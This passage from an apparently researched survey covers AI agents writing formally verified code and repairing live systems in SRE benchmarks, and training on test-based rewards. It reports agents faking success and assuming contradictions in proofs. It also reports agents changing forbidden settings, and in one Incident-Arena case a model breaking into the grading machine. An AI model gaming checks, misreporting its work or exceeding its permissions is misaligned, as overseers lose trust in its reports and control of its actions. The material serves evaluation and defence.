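The large gap between writing code and proving it correct has almost closed for single functions that already have a specification, but not yet for bigger programs. *Vero*, a benchmark from August 2026, requires agents to write and prove whole Lean projects made of several modules. It reports that the best agent fully solved 27 of 43 projects and that ten were not solved by any agent. It attributes the failures to trouble organising work across a project rather than a lack of skill at individual proofs. Agents had similar trouble when they built large systems without proofs.

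### How good the specifications are

Specifications have proved harder to judge than proofs, because no checker can access what the user meant. Zeng and colleagues propose an automatic test called the *equivalence score*. The verifier first checks that the program meets the specification, as usual, and then checks that the program's result is the only one the specification allows.

Suppose a function returns the larger of $a$ and $b$, and its postcondition requires only that the result be at least $a$. For $a=3$ and $b=5$, the specification allows a result of 4, but the function returns 5. The reverse check therefore fails, which shows that the specification is too weak.

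When Zeng and colleagues applied the score to three earlier Dafny benchmarks, only 76, 61 and 43 per cent of the examples passed. The lowest-scoring benchmark was never meant to have complete specifications, but experts had written many of the specifications in the other two. Models did much worse on new problems. Claude Sonnet 4 produced a matching program and specification for 75.8 per cent of the problems in one of the older benchmarks, but for none of the new ones in four tries. GPT-5 passed the equivalence score on 2.65 per cent of the new problems, often with a simplified program that did not do what the problem required.

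That last result shows the limit of the score, which compares the specification with the program and not with the request. If the specification and the program contain the same mistake, they match perfectly. The score can also fail a good specification, such as one that allows either of two equally cheap delivery options because the user doesn't care which the program picks.

Human-written specifications are unreliable too. Sosso and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 to audit CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks with human-written specifications. The audit found 80 of the 161 specifications arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 cases the fault was a mistake in the Lean code, often in a single symbol. For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element" might become "the list is not empty and the result is its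 largest element". No program can satisfy the second version when the list is empty.

Proof attempts revealed only about half of these errors. On 34 of the 81 tasks with a flawed specification or helper definition, Claude wrote a program and a proof that Lean accepted. It did so on 13 of the 17 tasks where the flaw made the specification too weak, and so easy to satisfy, compared with 21 of the other 64. Comparing two specifications for the same task caught far more errors than trying to prove a program against one of them.

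Claude may have been better at writing these specifications than the people were. With some guidance, it produced an acceptable one for 157 of the 161 tasks, though the agent itself judged which were acceptable and the researchers only inspected its reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 48.3 per cent on VeriContest, which uses a stricter test that runs each specification on right and wrong answers. The tasks also differ, so the two figures don't show how much models have improved.

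Faulty code can mislead a model that writes specifications, much as it misleads one that writes tests. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that when models wrote specifications for incorrect programs, most of the specifications did not accept the faulty program. Of GPT-5.5's specifications that did accept it, 82 per cent had followed the faulty code, and the rest were too weak to rule it out.

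### Verified programs that ignore part of the request

AlgoVeri measures how often a program passes the checker without following the request. It covers 77 textbook algorithms, with equivalent specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. A language model judges whether each verified program uses the requested algorithm. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of programs that passed the checker, and the second is the percentage that also passed this review.

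| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 55.8 / 40.3 | 26.0 / 24.7 | 9.1 / 7.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.4 / 42.9 | 14.3 / 11.7 | 23.4 / 11.7 |

Some of the rejected programs had cheated, for example by assuming a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Others used a simpler algorithm than the prompt requested. Bubble sort and merge sort both return a sorted list and so meet the same specification, but on a million items bubble sort takes thousands of times as many steps. A language model made these judgements, so the second figures are less certain than the first.

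Dafny was easiest for both models, partly because it has unlimited integers and manages memory automatically. Verus requires the program to handle integer limits and memory, and the models often got stuck on its syntax. In Lean, Gemini frequently cited theorems that do not exist. The ranking may not last, because Opus 5.5 later proved all of VeriContest in Lean. However, most of AlgoVeri's algorithms are harder to prove correct than competition problems, because their correctness depends on properties of an entire graph or tree.

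The success rate of AxDafny, an agent, varies widely with how much it has to write. It writes Dafny code, reads the verifier's errors and tries again, up to 20 times. On DafnyBench, where the program and specification are given and only the proof hints are missing, it succeeded on 92.7 per cent of 782 tasks. On 250 new competition problems, where it also had to write the program, it succeeded on 56.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.6 per cent, but it had only one attempt and no feedback.

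Breen and colleagues then translated the verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original tests on them. Only 38 of the 127 programs passed. Another 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory, but none failed by giving a wrong answer. The specifications required correct answers but set no limit on time or memory, so the agent could choose slow methods that were easier to prove correct. The translation also caused some of the delay, since Dafny's sets and maps run slowly in Python.

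The proofs covered every input but only the properties in the specification, while the tests covered only a few inputs but also measured speed. Later work has the same problem. *P³* (2026) notes that agents can satisfy VERINA and AlgoVeri specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially. A team that relies on proofs still needs to run the program on inputs of realistic size.

### Why most software has no formal specification

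Companies have mostly reserved formal verification for safety-critical software because it was expensive. Models have made the proofs cheap, but *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) notes that formal specifications are still rare in real codebases and costly to write.

Part of the work is making the decisions that a specification requires. The refund limit can be specified in one line, but the rest of the feature raises questions the shop's owner has probably never settled, such as what should happen if the payment service fails halfway through a refund, or whether two refunds on one order count together towards the limit. This is a stricter form of the oracle problem, because a human tester can use common sense where the requirements are vague and a proof checker cannot. Some requirements, such as a staff page that new employees find easy to use,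 have no useful formal version. Whenever the owner changes the policy, someone also has to update the specification and the proof.

A proof also depends on assumptions about what is outside the program. If the specification assumes that the payment service reads amounts in euros but it reads them in cents, the customer gets too small a refund even though the proof is valid. Likewise, a proof that assumes refunds happen one at a time does not cover two employees issuing refunds at the same moment.

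Formal verification makes most sense for small parts of a system where the rules are short and stable and mistakes are serious, such as payment limits, access permissions and the code that calculates balances. The team can test the rest of the software in the usual way, and pay particular attention to the assumptions the proofs depend on.

### How to inspect a specification

The user should read the specification and leave the proof to the checker. Specifications are often short enough for this to be manageable. In VERINA, the median specification has four lines, compared with nine for the median program, though the longest specification has 62.

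As with tests, it helps to have the model write the specification from the request alone, before any code exists. The user can then try it on worked examples. For the refund rule, the specification should accept "no approval" at 499 and 500 euros and "approval" at 501, and reject the opposite answer in each case. The one-way arrow would fail because it accepts "approval" at 499, and the version with `>=` would fail because it rejects "no approval" at 500. The examples need to include wrong answers because only those can show that a specification is too weak. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), earlier work found that running specifications on examples catches errors that a model misses when it only reads the specifications.

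Not every specification can be run in this way. Serbanuta and colleagues could validate only 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications with tests, partly because some cover too many values to try. For these, the user can think of a trivial program that might pass, such as one that always refuses, returns an empty list or returns its input unchanged, and ask the model to prove that it meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification needs another clause. Zhao and colleagues applied a related check to their harder tasks by removing one clause at a time. Without the clause requiring a sorting function to keep the same elements, for example, any sorted list would satisfy the specification.

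Preconditions need separate attention because the specification doesn't cover the inputs they exclude. If the refund function requires a positive amount, some other part of the program must reject negative ones. Preconditions that no input can meet are worse, because every program then passes. The user should find at least one ordinary input that meets all of them.

Another useful check is to have two fresh sessions write specifications from the same request and ask a model to prove them equivalent. If they differ, the model should produce an input on which they disagree, so the owner can settle the disagreement without reading any logic. The descriptions of 13 of the CLEVER tasks each had at least two defensible readings, so a disagreement does not always mean one specification is wrong.

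An owner who cannot read the specification can have a model translate it back into plain language, ideally one that has not seen the original request and so cannot repeat it. Zeng and colleagues tested such translations, and a second model judged 83 per cent of them faithful, so the owner should also look at the worked examples. Once the owner approves the specification, the team can let the agent rewrite the code and the proof freely, but should store the specification where the agent cannot edit it and send any proposed change to the owner.

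## Monitoring and repairing software in operation

Some bugs pass code review and integration tests and appear only after customers start using the software. Site reliability engineers (SREs) find and repair these bugs while the system keeps running. Amazon and Microsoft now offer agents for this work, and several benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents do it.

### From the first alert to a confirmed recovery

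Suppose the shop's refund function opens a connection to the database but does not close it when the payment service is slow to answer. The database allows only 100 connections at once. After a few hours of slow payments, none are free, and pages throughout the shop's site stop working.

The first step is to notice the fault. Monitoring tools raise an alert when a measurement crosses a set limit, for example when more than 10 per cent of requests fail. Many alerts matter little because they have ordinary causes, such as a server restart or a jump in traffic. The next step is to group the symptoms. If alerts come from checkout, login and refunds, for example, there could be three faults or one.

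To find the cause, the engineer searches logs (messages that programs write as they run), metrics (measurements over time, such as the number of open connections) and traces (records of the path a request took through the system). The engineer could then restart the refund service, which would free the connections and stop every alert, but the shop would fail again a few hours later. Restoring the previous version of the function would be a lasting repair. After the repair, the engineer confirms the recovery by watching real traffic until the measurements return to normal and stay there.

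Repair is the only step that involves generation, and it may not need new code. The other four steps are checking, but no specification gives the right value for every measurement, so the engineer has to compare the system with its own normal behaviour, which changes with the time of day and the number of customers.

### One incident at a time

In the easiest setting, the agent handles one incident at a time and knows that something is wrong. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 incidents in live applications running on Kubernetes, software that manages programs spread across many machines. Most incidents had a single fault, but some had several. The agent submitted a written diagnosis and then repaired the system. A language model graded the diagnosis with a checklist of nine questions, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A program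 checked the repair by confirming that the fault was gone and the application was healthy.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for a quiet system. The second is for a system with unrelated disturbances, such as a server that briefly restarts.

| Agent and model | Right diagnosis (%) | Repaired (%) | Both in one run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 / 62.6 | 75.6 / 76.3 | 60.7 / 53.7 |
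| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 / 51.5 | 78.5 / 61.1 | 54.8 / 39.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 / 59.3 | 63.7 / 61.9 | 53.3 / 45.9 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 26.7 |

One agent had the best diagnosis rate, 72.6 per cent, and another had the best repair rate, 78.5 per cent, but no agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault in more than 60.7 per cent of runs. The disturbances lowered the diagnosis rate by about ten percentage points for the three stronger agents, which tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

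Agents sometimes repaired faults they had misdiagnosed. Stratus, an agent built for this work, can undo a failed repair and try another. With Sonnet 4.6 on a quiet system, it repaired 89.2 per cent of the incidents it diagnosed correctly and 61.5 per cent of those it misdiagnosed. About three in ten of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Sometimes the agent corrected its diagnosis when the fault persisted. In other cases it recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that worked, without identifying the cause.

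Agents did much worse on 13 incidents of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without disturbances, Claude Code succeeded at both tasks 60.8 per cent of the time on incidents taken from those benchmarks and 28.2 per cent of the time on the new kinds. These figures are rough because there were so few incidents, and Claude Code even did better on the new kinds with disturbances than without.

In one of the new incidents, a hotel-booking application gave each internal request only 50 milliseconds to finish and retried it up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief load on the processor made the requests time out, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the processor had recovered. No agent identified both parts of the cause in any incident of this type. In another incident, a disk sometimes failed to return data. Every agent blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed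 checking the disk.

### Repairs that have to last

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a stricter test of repairs. The benchmark has 20 tasks set in three realistic applications, including a workplace chat service. An agent has an hour to repair the system and report that it is done. The researchers ran ten models at every available effort setting, three times per task, for 3,000 runs in all.

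A repair has to pass two sets of checks. The first measures errors and response times for three minutes of fresh traffic. The second restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds, and checks that the agent hasn't damaged data or changed anything outside the task's limits. The best configuration passed 64.3 per cent of the time, though the paper elsewhere gives the top model's pass rate as 60 and 65 per cent. Averaged over effort settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59.0 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54.0 per cent. With only 20 tasks, each average is uncertain by about 15 points either way.

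Service was back to normal in 2,129 runs, but 990 of those repairs failed the second set of checks because they were unsafe or did not last. A team that only waited for the alerts to clear would have accepted all 990.

The table shows what went wrong in the roughly 1,900 failed runs. A run can appear in more than one row.

| What went wrong | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| A planted fault, or the damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
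| The change did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent reported success while the service was still outside its normal limits | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting the task did not permit | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps before reporting | 317 |

Agents could have noticed many of these failures by watching for longer or by checking that they had saved the change permanently. The fourth row is harder to judge because some agents may have broken a limit they did not know about. The instructions were deliberately short, and the checks were hidden.

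Fu and colleagues conclude that the agents' main difficulty is stopping at the right time. In 1,638 runs, the agent took every action in the reference solution, but 672 of these runs failed. In about half of these failures, the agent reported success before the service had recovered, for instance while a backlog of messages was still clearing. In most of the rest, the agent broke a safety rule, sometimes by making a further change after the fix, such as raising the limit on database connections above its safe maximum.

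But incomplete repairs were more common. By the same counts, about 1,250 failed runs never included the whole fix. Poor checking contributed to these failures too. On the twelve tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the fix in 595 runs. They reported the job complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

An agent can test whether a system has recovered and still get the answer wrong. In one stress test, a modified task included a hidden process that restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved because it had tried writing to the database and happened to succeed just before the fault returned.

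Among runs with the whole fix, 71.7 per cent passed when the agent reported within two minutes of its last correct action, compared with 18.6 per cent when it took ten minutes or more. An agent whose repair has worked sees good measurements and can stop, while one whose repair has failed has a reason to keep working, so the difference doesn't mean that agents should check less. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent, which could be chance, and more than doubled the cost.

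Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a benchmark of faults in live databases. Human administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of the faults, and the best automated method repaired 17.9 per cent.

### Sixty overlapping faults

Real operations teams deal with overlapping incidents, in systems still affected by earlier ones. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a benchmark in which about sixty faults arrive over an hour, followed by half an hour without new ones. On average, around six faults are active at once, and at times ten or eleven are. Every two minutes, the agent gets the full history of alerts and a little under two minutes to work, but it isn't told when a fault begins. Depending on the application, between 39 and 76 per cent of alerts could belong to more than one active fault.

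The score gives credit for each stage of handling a fault. For fault $f$, let $a_f=1$ if the agent groups at least one of its alerts into a matching incident, $b_f=1$ if it names the right service and the right faulty part, and $c_f=1$ if it repairs the fault while it is active. Each is 0 otherwise. Let $d=1$ if the agent ever attempts a forbidden action, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 if it does not. With $N$ faults, the score is

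$$100\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\frac{1}{N}\sum_{f}\frac{a_f+a_fb_f+a_fb_fc_f}{3}.$$

The products mean that a later stage earns nothing unless the agent has also completed the earlier ones.

Suppose there are four faults. The agent groups the alerts for the first, then locates and repairs the fault, which earns 1 point. It groups the alerts for the second correctly but blames the wrong service, which earns 1/3. Restarting that service helps only briefly, so it would not count as a repair anyway. The agent fails to group the alerts for the other two faults, so they earn nothing. The score is $100\times(1+1/3)/4=33.3$. One attempt at a forbidden action, even a blocked one, would halve the score to 16.7.

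An agent that grouped every fault but located none would also score 33.3, so the results for each stage are more informative than the total. The table shows the share of faults that passed each stage for five of the combinations tested.

| Method and model | Grouped (%) | Located (%) | Repaired (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5 | 49.1 | 1.7 | 41.3 |
| Runbook, no model | 65.8 | 36.4 | 2.4 | 33.5 |
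| ORBIT, Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |

The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4 per cent of the faults while they were active. The *runbook*, a fixed list of responses to known alerts that uses no language model, had the second-best score and the highest repair rate. It returns a service to its previous version when requests fail or slow down, starts more copies when a service is unavailable, and responds to most other alerts with a restart.

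The winner, Keep-agent, also depends on fixed rules. It uses an open-source alert manager to group alerts that name the same part of the system, then calls a model once every two minutes to propose causes and repairs. Another method used the same model in the same way but also had it group the alerts, and scored 23.5 with Kimi K2.5. Simple rules therefore did the grouping part of the checking much better than the model did.

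Tian and colleagues used two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with a budget of under eight dollars per run, so these runs don't show what the strongest models can do. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because the same agent's scores ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 across three fault schedules for one application.

The repair rate is low partly because the benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes and does not count later repairs. In one run, Claude Code found the faulty service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. It then chose the right remedy, going back to the previous version, but the fault was removed two minutes later, before the repair could take effect.

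An agent repaired 0.6 per cent of faults in the full runs. In shorter runs where the faults stayed until the end, it repaired 50 per cent when there were five faults and 18.3 per cent when there were ten. Its ability to group alerts hardly changed. The shorter runs differed from the full runs in other ways, so the number of faults may not explain the whole difference in repair rates.

Intervening can also be worse than doing nothing. Tian and colleagues compared the number of failed or slow customer requests in each run with the number when nobody intervened. With the runbook, the number was 11 per cent higher. With the other methods, it ranged from 23 per cent lower to 51 per cent higher, but each comparison relied on a single recording without intervention.

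### Right answers without the evidence

An engineer deciding whether to act on an agent's diagnosis may be unable to tell a correct guess from a conclusion reached by careful investigation. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents had the evidence for their answers. They recorded 754 incidents so that every model could investigate the same evidence with the same twelve diagnostic tools. For each incident, they listed the facts an agent needs to connect the symptom to its cause, and allowed for different ways of finding them.

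In one incident, a currency conversion service received no requests because the routing rule sent them only to servers labelled "production", and the service's servers lacked that label. To establish this, an agent has to see that the service has no servers attached, read the rule, and read the servers' labels. An agent that stops after reading the rule may still name the right fault without having checked the labels.

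GPT-5 gave the right answer in 68 per cent of cases on each of two applications, but it gave nearly half of those correct answers without having collected all the evidence (33.1 per cent of all cases on one application and 29.4 per cent on the other). The models chose from a list of possible components and fault types, which made guessing easier than in real work.

Wang and colleagues checked by hand whether their lists of required facts were too strict. They examined 100 investigations in which three models had reached the right answer with incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at an error message without tracing its source. In 22, the evidence fitted more than one fault and the agent had guessed. In the other five, the agent had found the cause in a valid way that the lists did not include.

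By contrast, Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, collected all the evidence but still gave the wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. Rereading the evidence would help with such a model, whereas GPT-5 needed to gather more.

### When nothing is wrong

Most benchmarks of this kind contain a fault in every case, so an agent never has to conclude that the system is healthy. ORCA-bench, another 2026 benchmark, has 884 tasks with incidents and 195 in which nothing is wrong. Fu and colleagues report that the weakest model tested invented an implausible cause in 40 per cent of its reports. This figure is not a false alarm rate for healthy systems, but it shows why tests need to include them.

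Even a low false alarm rate causes trouble because a monitoring agent checks so often. An agent that looks at a system every two minutes makes 5,040 checks a week. If it wrongly reports a fault in 1 per cent of them, it raises about 50 false alarms. If the system has one real fault that week and the agent finds it, only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. Grouping repeated alarms would reduce their number, but engineers might still learn to ignore the agent.

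*DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) included some healthy systems in its monitoring tasks, and agents often mistook normal variation for a fault. They also missed real faults, usually because of how they monitored the system. In one task, a file server kept large downloads in memory and never released them. A single reading of its memory use looks normal, and only repeated readings show the growth. In 37 per cent of the failed monitoring runs analysed, the agent took one reading instead of watching continuously. In 26 per cent it answered without finishing the diagnosis, in 11 per cent it measured too rarely, and in the other 26 per cent it had the right data but misread it or did not analyse it.

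### Writing and monitoring in the same models

DevOps-Gym also tests the same models on building projects, fixing issues and writing tests, all in Java and Go. The table gives the percentage of tasks each combination completed. The models date from 2025, so the comparison between columns is more useful than the scores.

| Agent and model | Building | Monitoring | Fixing issues | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
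| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.9 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 13.9 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.6 | 14.7 | 23.9 | 11.6 |
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 24.1 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.7 | 11.8 | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V3.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 3.2 |

The last two columns give the fairest comparison of writing and checking, because they use the same 310 issues. A test counted as good only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the repaired one. All eight combinations that Tang and colleagues tried, including three not shown here, fixed more issues than they wrote good tests for.

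The monitoring scores are harder to compare with the others. There were only about 30 monitoring tasks, so the gap between Claude Code's scores for monitoring and fixing issues amounts to about one task. The agent also had to choose from five types of fault listed in the prompt, so random guessing would be right about 20 per cent of the time. Even the best monitoring score is therefore no evidence of skill. No agent completed any of the tasks that combined all four kinds of work.

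APEX-SWE made a similar comparison of eleven models in early 2026. It has "integration" tasks, in which the agent connects existing services, and 100 "observability" tasks, in which the agent finds a fault from logs and developers' discussions and then corrects the code. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest observability score, at 31.7 per cent, compared with its 49.3 per cent on integration. Ten models did worse on observability than on integration, and only DeepSeek V3.2 did better. But the observability tasks also require difficult repairs, with reference solutions of at least 100 lines across three or more files, so the lower scores don't measure diagnosis alone.

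The failed runs show that much of the difficulty lies in searching the logs. Each task's logs contain 10 to 20 lines about the fault among 500 to 1,000 lines of normal messages. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 began with a search that returned 15,729 characters and narrowed it to 264 that contained the relevant error. On the same task, DeepSeek V3.2 made one broad search, ignored a warning that the result was cut short, and changed the code based on what it had seen. Kottamasu and colleagues attribute 38 per cent of failures on these tasks to poor handling of such information and 28 per cent to insufficient verification.

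### Trying an agent on a live system

A team can start by giving the agent read-only access to alerts, logs and metrics. For each incident, the agent records which alerts belong together, what caused them and what repair it would make. The engineers handle the incident without seeing the agent's answer, then compare it with their own. The team should also run the agent at randomly chosen times when no incident is under way and count how often it reports a fault. The agent should include the searches that support each diagnosis, so an engineer can repeat them and check for missing steps between symptom and cause.

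Teams should first try an agent's repairs on a copy of the system with planted faults and simulated customers. Fu and colleagues ran every task once with a known good repair, which had to pass, and once with no action, which had to fail. A team can test its own checks in the same way. The trials should include overlapping faults, harmless disturbances and cases with no fault, and should compare the agent with both a simple runbook and doing nothing. If the runbook does as well as the agent, it is the better choice because it is cheaper and easier to predict.

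On the live system, the agent should begin with a few easily reversed actions, such as restarting a minor service or going back to its previous version. It should have no way to issue refunds or edit orders in the shop. A separate program has to enforce these limits, because instructions are not enough. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents with vague instructions went beyond what they were allowed to do in 56 to 68 per cent of runs.

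One example to follow is the enforcing program in SRE-Marathon, which checks the target of every change, limits how many changes the agent can make per run, and records attempts at forbidden actions. To do anything more serious than a restart, the agent must name an incident it has already reported. The tools that judge the agent's work also need protection from the agent. In an early version of Incident-Arena, Claude Opus 5 was given a badly built task that left out what it had to submit, and it broke into the machine that graded the repairs and ran its own code there.

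The agent should not decide alone that a repair has worked. A separate monitor can measure errors and response times under real traffic, confirm that the change would survive a restart, and look for missing or duplicated records. If the system does not recover within a set time, the monitor should undo the change and call an engineer. The team should keep an incident open for at least as long as the fault took to appear. The connection leak in the refund function, for example, takes hours to cause trouble, so three minutes of normal traffic would not show whether it had been fixed.

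The team can permit more kinds of action as evidence builds up, but it should track the results for each kind separately, because success at restarting services is weak evidence of skill at changing a database. Even if the first 30 repairs of one kind all work, the agent's underlying failure rate for that kind could still be almost one in ten.

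## Training a model to check as well as it writes

Models write code better than they check it partly because of how they are trained. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually improve its coding with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score for coding tasks usually comes from running tests, so developers have plenty of automatic rewards for writing code, but rewards for checking it are harder to produce.

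### One training step

Suppose the task is the refund rule, under which only refunds above 500 euros need approval. The model writes eight programs: three correct ones, two with the `>=` bug, and three that are badly broken. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. A common method called GRPO then gives each program $i$ an *advantage*,

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

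where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The table shows the advantages under three test suites that differ only at 500 euros.

| Programs | No test at 500 | Wrong test at 500 | Right test at 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | +0.77 | −0.58 | +1.29 |
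| Two with the `>=` bug | +0.77 | +1.73 | −0.77 |
| Three badly broken | −1.29 | −0.58 | −0.77 |

If no test covers a refund of exactly 500 euros, training encourages the faulty programs as much as the correct ones. If a test wrongly expects a 500-euro refund to wait, training discourages the correct programs and strongly encourages the bug. If all eight programs pass, or all fail, the model learns nothing from the task. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) note the same weakness in *SWE-RM*, writing that tests cannot distinguish between two successful attempts or between two failed ones.

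A developer has to score a test by running it on programs already known to be correct or wrong, and has to score a review on a change whose bugs somebody has already found. A survey, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), notes that developers can often score an ordinary repair by compiling and testing the program. For security vulnerabilities, however, running the code often gives a weak signal or none, so methods for detecting them rely on labeled examples. Many developers therefore train models only to write code. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) lists several well-known methods that do this.

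Training a model to write does not reliably make it better at checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems. One version earned rewards for right answers, and the other only for judging correctly whether its own answers were right. The table gives each version's accuracy at judging another model's solutions and its average score on six maths benchmarks.

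| Model size | Judging, untrained (%) | Judging, trained to solve (%) | Judging, trained to judge (%) | Solving, trained to solve (%) | Solving, trained to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's ability to judge and made the middle-sized model worse at it. At 7 billion parameters, it improved judgement nearly as much as training to judge did, so the two skills may be less separate in larger models. The models trained only to judge solved problems about as well as the others and used roughly 25% to 75% fewer tokens.

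A maths problem has a known final answer, so a model's judgement of a solution is easy to score. In code, the labels would usually come from tests, and a model trained on them could learn to accept errors the tests miss. The approach can still be useful. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large reasoning model that generated well but checked its own work poorly, and reports that adding a self-verification phase made the model learn faster.

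### How much harm wrong rewards do

According to the theory in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training improves a model as long as the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones ($a>b$). When $a<b$, wrong answers come to dominate. In the refund example, $a-b$ is 0.6 with no test at 500 and −0.4 with the wrong test.

A positive value does not rule out a persistent error. With no test at 500, the `>=` bug passes every time, so the reward never penalizes it. Experiments such as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) flip test verdicts at random and do not model such blind spots. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning. False acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stop its progress or make it collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first.

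*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of ordinary weak tests by training two copies of a small model on the same 250 beginners' Python tasks. One copy trained with about three original tests per task, and the other with about a hundred stronger ones. The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points. An audit confirmed that 48 per cent of the rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests were wrong.

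On new tasks, however, the two copies differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The share of false rewards did not grow during training, and the model had made the same mistakes before training began. Training with weak tests apparently left old errors in place but did not teach the model to exploit the tests. Two other model families gave similar overall results. But all the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the main runs lasted 400 steps, so a stronger model might still learn to exploit such tests over a longer run.

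### A ceiling set by the checker

Tests also determine which programs a model learns from when it trains on examples instead of rewards. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues, 2025), a strong model, usually DeepSeek-V3, wrote programming problems, solutions and tests. The researchers kept solutions that passed enough tests and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 70,000 of them and a fixed set of public code.

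A *verification ceiling* is the limit that the checker places on the quality and variety of the training examples. If the tests wrongly reject a correct solution, the model never trains on it, however useful it would have been.

Better tests raised the trained model's scores. In the simplest setting, the test writer was given only the problem. The average score rose by 3 percentage points when the test writer was also given a candidate solution and the existing tests, and had to target unusual cases and untested logic. Requiring each new test to fail at least one of several candidate solutions added about another percentage point. All three settings used the same number of training examples.

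Adding a second test of the same kind to each problem raised the score by 3 points, but with three or four tests the score fell. Each extra test could be faulty and reject a good solution. This happened most on hard problems, so the remaining examples were easier. In a separate comparison, training on a set with more hard problems gave a score 6 points higher than training on one with more easy problems, even though solutions in both sets had to pass only 60 per cent of their tests.

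Filtering solutions less strictly helped when the tests were good. In most programming languages, accepting solutions that passed 60 to 80 per cent of their tests gave better results than requiring them to pass every test. On one difficult benchmark, lowering the requirement to 70 per cent raised the score by a point with the richer tests but reduced it by half a point with the simplest ones, which then let through too much bad code.

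Programmers who examined the simplest tests for 300 Python solutions judged 21 per cent of the tests correct and complete. They judged another 54 per cent correct but found that they missed cases. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49 per cent passed tests written by junior programmers.

These results show that a poor checker discards good training examples, but they don't establish as firm a limit as the word "ceiling" suggests. Gureja and colleagues also trained models on two sets of solutions to the same problems. One set passed 85 per cent of its tests on average and the other only 5 per cent, but the resulting models' scores differed by 3 points. Many of the failing solutions may have been correct, or the model may have learned useful things from wrong ones. The experiments also used a single small model and did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model can adapt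 to its checker's weaknesses.

### Four checkers in *The Verification Horizon*

The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, studied both kinds of training in *The Verification Horizon*. The paper judges a checking signal by three qualities. *Scalability* means that developers can produce the signal with few resources in the quantities training needs. *Faithfulness* is how much of the user's intent the signal reflects. *Robustness* means that the signal's verdicts stay faithful on unusual inputs and while a model is learning to score well on them.

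The paper argues that most checkers have only two of these properties. Tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover little of what the software is meant to do. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there are too few of them. The team then tried four kinds of checker.

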